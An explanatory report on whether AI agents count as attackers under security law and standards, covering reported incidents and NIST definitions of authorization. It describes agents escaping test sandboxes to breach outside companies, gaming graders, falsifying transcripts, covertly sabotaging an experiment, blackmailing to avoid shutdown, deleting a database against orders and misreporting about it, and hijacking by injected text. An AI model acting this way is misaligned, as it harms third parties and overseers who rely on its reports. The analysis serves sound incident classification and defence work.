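# Can an AI system itself be the attacker under security law and standards?

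## What makes an AI agent hard to classify as an attacker

In computer security, an attacker is usually a person who gets into a system, or uses one, without the right to. Hacking laws, security standards and breach-reporting rules developed around such people, whether strangers breaking in from outside or employees abusing a key. An AI agent is harder to classify because it is software that may hold valid credentials issued by its own company, and it can still leak data or destroy files against that company's wishes without any outsider being involved. Someone then has to decide whether the event was an attack, an insider incident, a crime, a breach to report to a regulator, or just a software failure. These labels carry different duties, and more than one may apply.

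### Agents and their credentials

An *AI agent* is a system in which an AI model uses software tools to take actions, often without a human approving each one. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model and the software around it, called "scaffolding", that gives the model its tools. The model is usually a large language model, which by itself can only take in and produce text. The scaffolding gives it a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a database search for an unpaid invoice. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next request. An agent that goes wrong may have already acted, for example by sending an email, whereas a person can still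 decide whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

An agent has a *developer*, which trained the model, and an *operator*, which deploys the agent and gives it tasks and credentials. One company can be both.

A database or mail server admits an agent the way it admits any other program, by checking a credential such as a password, or a key or token (a long string of characters that works like a password). In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe the shortcuts people take. Some people share their own logins with agents. Others give agents long-lived API keys (strings that let a program call an online service), which often sit unprotected in configuration files. Others run the agent on a laptop under the local user's account, which gives it access to everything that user can reach. An API key doesn't prove who holds it, and an agent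 using a person's login can leave the same trace as that person. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

### Permission, authorization and what the operator wanted

When people call an agent's action "allowed", they may mean any of three things. *Permission* is what a technical control lets an account or program do. *Authorization* is the right to do something, as a standard or a law defines it. *Operator intent* is what the organisation wanted.

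An agent's permission, its authorization and what its owner wants can all differ, as they can for an office cleaner. The cleaner's key opens every room, so the cleaner has permission, in the technical sense, to enter the finance director's office at midnight. The contract, which is roughly the authorization, covers weekday evenings. The company wants the cleaner to wipe the desks without reading the letters on them, but nobody wrote that down. Authorization can also be wider than permission. For example, a doctor may be entitled to see a patient's file but be locked out by a wrong setting.

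The gaps often matter little with human staff, since most cleaners know without being told not to read the letters. An agent works from a short written task and may complete it in a way no one expected. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. It might switch off security updates because they force reboots. This is called *specification gaming*, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

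The obvious remedy is to cut permission down until it matches intent, but this is hard to do for an agent. Security engineers call the principle *least privilege*, meaning that an account gets only the access its work requires. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". That question is still open. If the operator could list every step in advance, an ordinary script would do the job, so operators give agents some extra access. Access controls also can't fully capture what an operator intends. A database can check whether an account may read a given record, but it usually can't check whether a billing ticket made reading that record necessary.

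### Four situations

*Misuse* is the case where a person uses an agent to attack someone else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an espionage group that it links to Russia in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The group set agents to watch whether security products had detected its malware. When one had, the agents modified the malware and rebuilt it until nothing flagged it. In most of the operations that Anthropic reports, AI did the executing or the orchestrating, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This is the easy case to classify. There is a person, the person had no right to be in the victim's systems, and the agent is a tool, however much of the labour it does. (Elsewhere Anthropic found that all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity fitted existing categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers'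 techniques, although the catalogue has no entry for an AI directing an operation with no human intervention.)

*Hijacking* is when an outsider steers an agent that belongs to someone else. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence planted in an email as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Hijacking is an example of what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, where someone with little access manipulates a program that has a lot. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the hackers who took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026 used one of its internal AI tools. Here too, the agent is more like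 a tricked employee than a thief, and a person is to blame even if nobody ever identifies them.

In a *boundary-crossing act*, an agent enters a system or account that nobody gave it access to while carrying out its task. This can happen without an outsider. Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST warn that even tightly restricted agents may exploit a software flaw or come across orphaned credentials, which are logins that still work but that no one maintains. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that in tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, with safeguards lowered, a model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. There may be no human intruder in such cases, but an investigator can at least identify the boundary that the agent crossed.

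A *within-permission act* is something an agent does that every technical control allows but the operator doesn't want. The cause is often *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer or operator did not intend. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated workplaces built to look for it. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 runs as an agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is winding up his company and telling investors that there is $180,000 to distribute. The files show that $35,000 went to Marcus's personal account. In some runs, the model helped him cover this up. In another, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and then, after Marcus had told it to stop taking actions, warned investors not to rely on his figures. On any ordinary reading, the order to stop changed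 what the agent was authorized to do, although the agent could still do the same things on the laptop.

Real incidents can be hard to classify because reports may omit how the AI agent gained access. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo the removal. The assistant crossed a boundary if it exploited a flaw to get into parts of the system closed to customers, but not if the gym had left those functions open to any customer. The Directorate did not say which happened.

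Harmful acts within an agent's permissions are the hardest to classify, partly because each step looks normal. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that an agent can cause harm through a combination of authorized actions, none of which is harmful alone. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and send email, so a control that checks each action separately will pass both, even if together they leak a record. There is also no person to identify as the attacker. The act is wrong because the operator didn't want it, but the operator's wishes may never have been written down. Investigators then have to reconstruct them from the account of a company that has a strong reason to deny it wanted the act.

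It is also hard to tell whether an agent acted knowingly. Lynch and colleagues distinguish a model that made an ordinary mistake from one that recognised the conflict with its operator and went ahead anyway. To tell which occurred, they read the model's reasoning text, look at what alternatives it had, and compare similar runs of the same scenario. They treat the reasoning text with caution because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour. An operator investigating an incident usually has only one run to examine, so cannot compare runs in this way.

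In many incidents, a harmful act within an agent's permissions is probably the result of bad configuration and not a security event at all, as when a backup script deletes the wrong folder. That view is harder to maintain when the agent conceals what it did, which a backup script does not do. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at an AI lab that had overruled its objections to an experiment. The model planted a substitute data file full of zeros, so that the experiment would do nothing, and then reported a successful run. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20, its output mentioned that the situation might be a test, which makes the result somewhat harder to interpret.

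### Who acted, whether the access was allowed, and what harm resulted

Laws and standards classify such events using different combinations of three kinds of test. An *actor test* concerns who acted, especially whether the actor must be a person. An *access test* concerns whether the access was allowed, and the answer depends heavily on whether "allowed" means permission, authorization or the operator's wishes. A *harm test* concerns what resulted, such as exposed records, a stopped service or clean-up costs.

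The US government defines insider threat as the threat that an insider will use "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to national security. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, who quote this definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), point out that most such frameworks refer to "a person". In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue that replacing "person" with "entity" makes the definition of an insider work for AIs. They are right about the definition, but a prosecutor has to apply the word the legislature chose.

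A test based on harm can cover cases that a test based on the actor misses. In its request for information, NIST lists risks from "uncompromised models", which nobody has attacked or tampered with but whose behaviour may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information (roughly, whether it stays secret, correct and accessible). Information can lose any of these properties no matter who or what is responsible.

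The four situations come out quite differently under the actor and access tests:

| Situation | Person behind the harmful act | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The agent's operator | The victim gave none |
| Hijacking | An outsider | The operator gave it to the agent, and the outsider exploits it |
| Boundary-crossing act | Nobody evident | Nobody gave it |
| Within-permission act | Nobody evident | The operator gave it |

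The harm can be the same in every row. When an agent acts within its permissions, harm may be the only one of the three tests that has a clear answer.

### A constructed case

In variant A, a hypothetical case, a company deploys an agent to resolve billing tickets and gives it read access to 40,000 customer records and the right to send email. Overnight, the agent reads 12,000 records unrelated to any ticket and emails 300 of them to an outside body that it has concluded should be warned. Nobody has hijacked the agent, no control blocks it, and all its actions are within its permissions. Responding to the incident costs the company $18,000.

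An AI agent could leak confidential material without an outside attacker, though this is probably uncommon. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case involving an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information, but there a malicious actor gets in through a scheduling component. Lynch and colleagues tested for leaks without such an actor, in a simulation where an AI company publishes a misleading safety claim and tells the agent to drop its objections. They ran 13 models 20 times each. The model sent confidential material outside the company in nine of the 260 runs, and no single model did so more than three times. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to produce failures, so this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary offices.

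In variant B, the agent does all the same things and also uses a password it found to enter a partner company's server. The password works, so the server technically permits the entry. But neither the partner nor the operator gave the agent that access, which makes the entry a boundary-crossing act. It also involves a second company that never agreed to have the agent on its systems.

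## Establishing what the agent did and what it had been allowed to do

An investigator has to establish six facts before choosing a label for an event:

1. Whose credentials the agent used. It may have used its own, a person's, a login that many agents share, or one it came across.
2. What the operator told the agent. The investigator needs the exact text of the task, the standing instructions and any later order, such as an order to stop.
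3. What each control allowed. Settings change, so what matters is how they stood at the time, including any safeguards that someone had switched off.
4. Whether an outsider steered the agent. The evidence is in what the agent read, since any email, web page or file may contain planted instructions.
5. Which systems the agent reached. Its *transcript*, the running record of its reasoning and its use of tools, gives one account. The logs of the systems it entered give another.
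6. Who noticed, and when. The dates affect any duty to report, and they often turn up an earlier warning that nobody followed up.

Credentials and settings establish the agent's permission. The operator's instructions are the main evidence of its authorization, and they are also the evidence most often incomplete, though nobody seems to have counted. In several of the cases below, the missing record is a written limit on which systems the agent could touch or what it could do with a tool it had. Operators usually keep a record of the task they set, but a task describes the result they wanted. Without a written limit, an investigator can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or did something nobody had thought to forbid.

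### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its live systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but didn't know which model was behind it or who was running the model.

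OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. The company had been using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It explained that it runs this test without its classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the most a model can do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that come with OpenAI's products. Their test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

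According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and on 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain further access. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live site, obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

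OpenAI did not identify its own models as the attacker until 20 July, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines and four days after Hugging Face made the breach public. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on 19 July about odd activity inside OpenAI's own network, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigation had also turned up one of OpenAI's server names. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records, which an operator can do only if it knows there is a victim to contact.

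OpenAI had earlier warnings too. On 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and patched it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

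OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared internal server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the episode for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Many joined soon after reading the messages, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The event remains a boundary-crossing act because the messages came from other OpenAI agents and not from an outsider, even though an agent that changes course because of a message it reads looks a lot like a hijacked one.

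The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they wanted to cheat by finding the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many were already confident their tasks were impossible. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and neither describes a wish to hurt Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". His company had by then reported the intrusion to the police, however, and who might be legally liable is a separate question.

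Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps a second log, but an outside investigator can't assume that every operator does. It is safer to check an agent's transcript against records the agent can't alter.

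### A faulty test environment and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environment.

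Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious harm. In four runs, it extracted credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to gain further access. A third model, an internal research version, compromised another company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

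The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had detected nothing. Hugging Face's alarms, by contrast, were good enough to catch its intruder within days, so the number of known cases is probably a poor guide to the total.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models did the task they were given while holding a false belief about where they were. That seems fair for much of what happened. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognized in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real. In two runs it explained this away by supposing that the company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop for this reason in any of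 the four. Anthropic thinks that a prompt spelling out which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. Such a prompt would also have given investigators a written limit on what the models were allowed to do, which they lacked.

Other developers then reported trouble with Irregular's tests. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access, and said the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta did not confirm the name, as Security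 Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* notes, and Irregular described the problem as the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar accident, in which a fictional target in one of Irregular's exercises happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the website, then found and used its operating credentials. A news account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison describes three intrusions by Gemini in May, each of which the model stopped after determining that the systems were real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not disclose them publicly until a newspaper asked.

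Models from four leading developers have broken into strangers' systems during tests by one company. At least three of the developers' cases go back to the same sort of mistake in the test environment, so the four should not be counted as independent warnings about AI models. They do show that models from different developers will attack a real system when someone gives them a hacking task and leaves them able to reach it.

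### Agents that had been given the internet

Cases are harder to classify when the operator meant the agent to have internet access. The best example comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July a security monitor flagged data leaving one of the machines, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

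AISI had told the agents which practice networks they could attack and had named several systems that were off limits. It had not told them how they could use the internet, which it had provided so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI intended to authorize activity only on the practice networks, but nobody seems to have stated that limit explicitly in the prompt. The agents therefore had very wide permission under a narrow and partly unstated authorization.

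The 19 actions don't all belong in one category. Signing up for public internet services was a within-permission act, because the controls allowed it even though AISI didn't want it. Reusing an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed in public was a boundary-crossing act, because nobody had given GPT-5.6 Sol that token. The attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project would have crossed boundaries on other people's machines if a human maintainer hadn't refused the code. An investigator does better to classify each action separately than to label the whole event, especially since a prosecutor or regulator may care about only one action.

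In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a public website with figures about the national health insurance scheme. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) draws on the official transcript of Anthony Albanese's remarks. An internal OpenAI model was doing research on the web and kept running into blocks. It found ways around them, opened files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there is no evidence it saw patient records.

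Here the model had a legitimate reason to visit the site, and its task was to look things up, but it crossed a boundary when it went past the blocks. OpenAI found the activity in August, during a wider review, and told Australian officials on 10 September. Albanese complained that this was far too slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also suggest delays and worry in Canberra.

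An incident on a German wiki is harder to classify. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over the site, which Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes as communally edited, and used it as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), they swapped tips there on cheating in tests, and OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of this. If the wiki let any visitor edit its pages, the agents may not have got past any technical barrier, even though the owners plainly hadn't set it up for this. Researchers cited in Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) think other sites were involved too.

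eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face event as a traditional security incident, because it had security impacts on OpenAI and others, and treated the wiki event as a case of misalignment. OpenAI was classifying the events by harm, which lets the company whose agents caused an event judge how much harm they did. The wiki's owners might have judged differently.

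### Harm within permissions

The chain of events that ended at Hugging Face began in May 2026, when agents in training at OpenAI started leaving each other notes on an internal server. They used a shared login that OpenAI had given them for downloading software packages. The login also allowed them to upload files, and OpenAI states explicitly that they exploited no vulnerability in doing so.

Nothing had leaked or broken at that stage, so most security teams would have seen little to report. Yet within weeks agents were using the board to share ways of reaching the internet. In early July, the incident response leaders still hadn't grasped its significance. The shared login probably made this harder, because an access log that records only the login can't show which agent did what.

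A more familiar accident happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent had the access it needed to modify the database. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit apologised and took steps to separate development databases from production ones.

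Lemkin, the operator, had written down what he wanted more than once, so there is hardly any doubt about it, which is unusual for an act within an agent's permissions. The technical control allowed the deletion even though his instruction forbade it. Why the agent did it remains unclear. A person who deleted a database during a freeze and then gave false information about the backups would face hard questions about motive, but a language model can make a confident, mistaken statement about backups without intending to deceive.

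In March 2026, an agent at Meta caused a serious exposure just by posting advice. An employee had asked the agent for help with a colleague's question, and the agent posted an answer to the colleague without the employee's direction. The colleague followed the advice, and for about two hours some engineers could access systems they had no permission to see. Meta rated the event "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. The colleague changed the settings using their own permissions, and the agent did not access the systems itself, so an investigator who looked only at access logs would find a human error and might never learn that an agent was involved.

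### What experiments add

Researchers, unlike most investigators, can run the same scenario many times and compare the results, including with models that stay inside their permissions.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is now mainly of historical interest, but it set the pattern for later work. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as email agents that could read and send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from company email that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and intends to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The agent sent the threats from an account it was entitled to use, so no access control would have stopped them.

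The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, so those rates are useless as an estimate for real offices. In the summer 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, described earlier, newer models rarely leaked information, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged an experiment by quietly substituting a data file, which is much harder to notice than a blackmail email. The scenarios differ too much from those of 2025 for the results to show a trend.

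Deliberately poor work would be even harder to detect. Instead of refusing a task that conflicts with how its developer trained it, an agent could submit a weak result and present it as its best effort.

All six facts would look normal. The agent used its own credentials, the controls allowed what it did, no outsider was involved, and it reached no system it shouldn't have. A manager reading a single run would see mediocre work on a hard problem. Only someone who compared many runs could see that the agent did worse on one kind of task than on others of the same difficulty.

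The concealment would make this a within-permission act. An agent that pretends to try a task, instead of declining it, keeps its operator from giving the work to someone else.

It is disputed how far the laboratory results apply to agents in ordinary use, and there are good reasons to avoid both overstating and understating this. The test conditions were extreme. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that set. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

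But a customer's agent also meets tasks it can't complete, such as when a password has expired, and few companies watch their agents as closely as a testing institute does. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. And the companies that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into were real. The laboratory results show that models can do these things without being asked, but not how often deployed agents do them, and nobody has published a good estimate of that rate.

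### Sorting the cases

None of the incidents in this section is misuse, because no person set out to attack the victims, and none is hijacking, because no investigator has found an outsider steering the agents. The theft from Binance, in which hackers used one of the company's own AI tools, is still the clearest example of hijacking, and the espionage that Anthropic described is an example of misuse. For incidents that are neither, the question is whether anyone gave the agent the access it used.

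| Case | Situation | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Boundary-crossing act | The agents used credentials that nobody had given them |
| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google | Boundary-crossing act | The victims had never agreed to take part |
| Australian statistics portal | Boundary-crossing act | The agent went past blocks to files that were not public |
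| AISI, reuse of a stray token | Boundary-crossing act | The token was not the agent's to use |
| AISI, sign-ups to public services | Within-permission act | AISI had left the internet open |
| German wiki | Unsettled | It depends on what the site and OpenAI each allowed |
| Notes on OpenAI's package server | Within-permission act | OpenAI had issued the login |
| Replit's deleted database | Within-permission act | The agent had access to modify it |
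| Meta's internal advice | Within-permission act | The agent only posted text, and an employee acted on it |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Within-permission act | The models used only the access they had |

The same six steps apply to the constructed case of the billing agent. In variant A, the agent used its own credentials, every control allowed what it did, and no outsider was involved. The logs show which customer records it read and which it sent away. The remaining step is to establish what the company told the agent. If the company wrote that the agent may open only the records that a ticket requires, the agent's authorization was narrower than its permission, and the agent exceeded that authorization. If the company wrote only "resolve billing tickets", it will have to argue that the limit was obvious.

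In variant B, the same doubt applies to the customer records but not to the partner's server. The agent got into the server with a password it had found, and the billing company could not have given it the partner's consent, however it worded its instructions.

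## How security standards define authorization

Investigators who know what an agent did and what its operator told it still need a definition of authorization to decide whether its actions were authorized. Some definitions in security standards depend on the access that an organisation has set up in its systems, and others depend on what the organisation approved. The billing agent's actions in the constructed case can be authorized under one kind of definition and unauthorized under the other.

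### The definitions

NIST's *Glossary* collects terms from NIST publications and a US national security glossary, with a warning not to treat them as "official" or "preferred". Its entry for *authorization* has about a dozen definitions. Some describe a right that someone holds, and others describe the moment when software checks whether a requested action is approved. Several describe a senior official's decision to let a whole system operate, which doesn't show whether a particular act by an agent was authorized.

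The definitions based on a right draw on RFC 4949, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which defines authorization as "an approval that is granted to a system entity" to access a system resource. A *system entity* is an active part of a system, such as a person, a group of people or an automated process. Programs, including AI agents, can therefore hold an authorization. The 2015 glossary from CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for US national security systems, explicitly includes programs, defining authorization as "access privileges granted to a user, program, or process".

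For CNSS, *authorized user* is a narrower term. It covers only an "appropriately cleared individual" who needs access for "a lawful government purpose". Under these definitions, an AI agent in a government office could hold an authorization without being an authorized user. Shirey applies the term to any system entity that has received an authorization for the resource it accesses, but warns that people use the term in many ways and that writers should define it.

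Definitions of *user* also differ on whether the term includes machines. Among those NIST has gathered, one covers only "a human entity", while another covers an entity, "human or machine", that has a user ID and is held accountable for its actions through the audit system. In NIST's main catalogue of security controls, a user is an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf.

*Access control* usually means the process of granting or denying requests. NIST's entry for the term also includes a narrower definition, the decision to permit or deny access. An older international standard, ISO 7498-2, which Shirey quotes, defines it more broadly as preventing unauthorized use of a resource, including "use of a resource in an unauthorized manner". The last phrase covers someone who is entitled to use a resource but uses it in the wrong way.

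| Term | Can a program qualify? | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization (Shirey) | Yes, as a system entity | Not stated |
| Authorization (CNSS) | Yes, by name | Not stated |
| Authorized user (Shirey) | Yes, as a system entity | Not stated |
| Authorized user (CNSS) | No, only an individual | Yes, it must be a lawful government purpose |
| User (NIST's control catalogue) | Yes, if it acts for an individual | Not stated |
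| Access control (ISO 7498-2) | Not stated | Partly, since the manner of use counts |

### Whether an agent acts "on behalf of" a user

NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a control on access enforcement. The control requires a system to enforce "approved authorizations" and applies to "users or processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent that sorts an employee's email at the employee's request easily fits that description.

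The phrase fits less obviously once the agent does something the employee doesn't want, since in ordinary English an accountant who empties a client's bank account is no longer acting on the client's behalf. In access control, though, the phrase seems to be about whose privileges a program runs with. Shirey defines a *subject* as a process that represents someone and runs with the privileges granted to them, whatever it then does with those privileges. An optional addition to NIST's control combines two kinds of access policy to stop a "single compromised user or process" from compromising the whole system. That addition would make no sense if the control didn't cover compromised processes, and a disobedient agent is covered for the same reason.

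Other parts of the catalogue plainly refer to people. NIST defines an *organizational user* as an employee or an individual with equivalent status, such as a contractor. Another optional control prohibits privileged access, such as an administrator's, by anyone who is not an organizational user. Read literally, it would bar a company's own agent from any administrative work, because the agent is not an individual. It would also bar much ordinary maintenance software, so the literal reading can hardly be the intended one. An auditor has to decide whether to treat the agent as an extension of an employee or as a system process, to which other controls apply.

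Shirey's 2007 glossary advises against using "system user" for a mixed set of persons and processes, because a security policy might then have two conflicting interpretations. NIST's definition of a user includes both, which did little harm while the processes were print jobs and backup scripts. NIST made a minor update to its catalogue of controls in August 2025, but the list of changes included none to the controls on accounts, access enforcement or least privilege.

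### Least privilege and assigned tasks

Least privilege is the control in the catalogue that comes closest to addressing the purpose of access. It requires an organisation to allow only those authorized accesses that are "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Its accompanying discussion extends the principle to system processes, which should run with no more privilege than the organisation's work requires.

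Suppose an agent's assigned task is to resolve billing tickets. Reading a record that no ticket mentions isn't necessary for that task, but the least-privilege control doesn't quite make it unauthorized. The control places a duty on the organisation that grants access. If the organisation gives an agent more access than the task needs, it has broken the principle of least privilege, but the extra access may still be authorized. Under a companion control, organisations should review privileges periodically and remove any they no longer need, which implies that an account keeps an unneeded privilege until someone removes it.

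Agents left each other notes on OpenAI's package server, where their login let them upload files as well as download them. Under the principle of least privilege, giving them upload access was OpenAI's mistake, but the principle alone doesn't determine whether the agents were authorized to upload.

NIST addresses purpose more directly in its control on managing accounts. It tells organisations to authorize access based on a valid access authorization, the "intended system usage" and any other attributes they choose, so the approving manager is supposed to consider what the access is for. An organisation can also have the system enforce conditions on an account, such as the hours or days when it may be used, but these are only a rough proxy for purpose. A rule that the billing agent may work only between nine and five would have stopped the overnight reading in variant A, but the agent could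 have read the same 12,000 records during the day.

### How a system decides whether to allow an action

Consider an agent whose user asks it to summarise an inbox. To do so it needs to read mail, but the user has connected it with a token that covers both reading and sending, perhaps because the mail service offered only the one option. While reading, the agent finds an angry message from a customer and decides to send an apology with an offer of a refund. The mail server handles the request in roughly five steps:

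1. **Identity.** The request names the mailbox or account that the agent is acting for.
2. **Credential.** The server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and belongs to that account.
3. **Scope.** The server looks up which actions the token covers, and finds both reading and sending.
4. **Policy.** The server applies any further rules, such as a daily limit on messages or a ban on certain attachments.
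5. **Decision.** Nothing has failed, so the server allows the request and the apology goes out.

The server's checks don't take the user's purpose into account. The user gave the instruction to summarise to the model as text. When the model decides to send a message, the scaffolding turns that decision into a request containing an address, a subject line and some text, but not the user's instruction. The server has no rule that would use the instruction, so it would treat the same request the same way if the user had asked for the apology.

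In *attribute-based access control*, a more elaborate system, the decision can depend on a user's job, the type of action, the time and place, and how sensitive the file is. NIST doesn't include purpose among its examples, but organisations may define their own attributes, so an organisation could require every request to state a purpose. The agent would normally state that purpose itself, so an agent whose own reasoning had led it to send an apology could label the request "customer support". The label is more reliable if the server can check it against a record that the agent can't change, such as a list of open tickets. Credentials limited to one task build on the same idea.

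Systems also differ in what they let an agent do with information after reading it. Under *discretionary access control*, the policy can let anyone who has read a file pass it on. *Mandatory access control* can forbid this. It began with classified documents, where someone cleared to read a secret file must not copy it to a person without clearance. NIST also has separate controls on where information may travel, regardless of who may read it.

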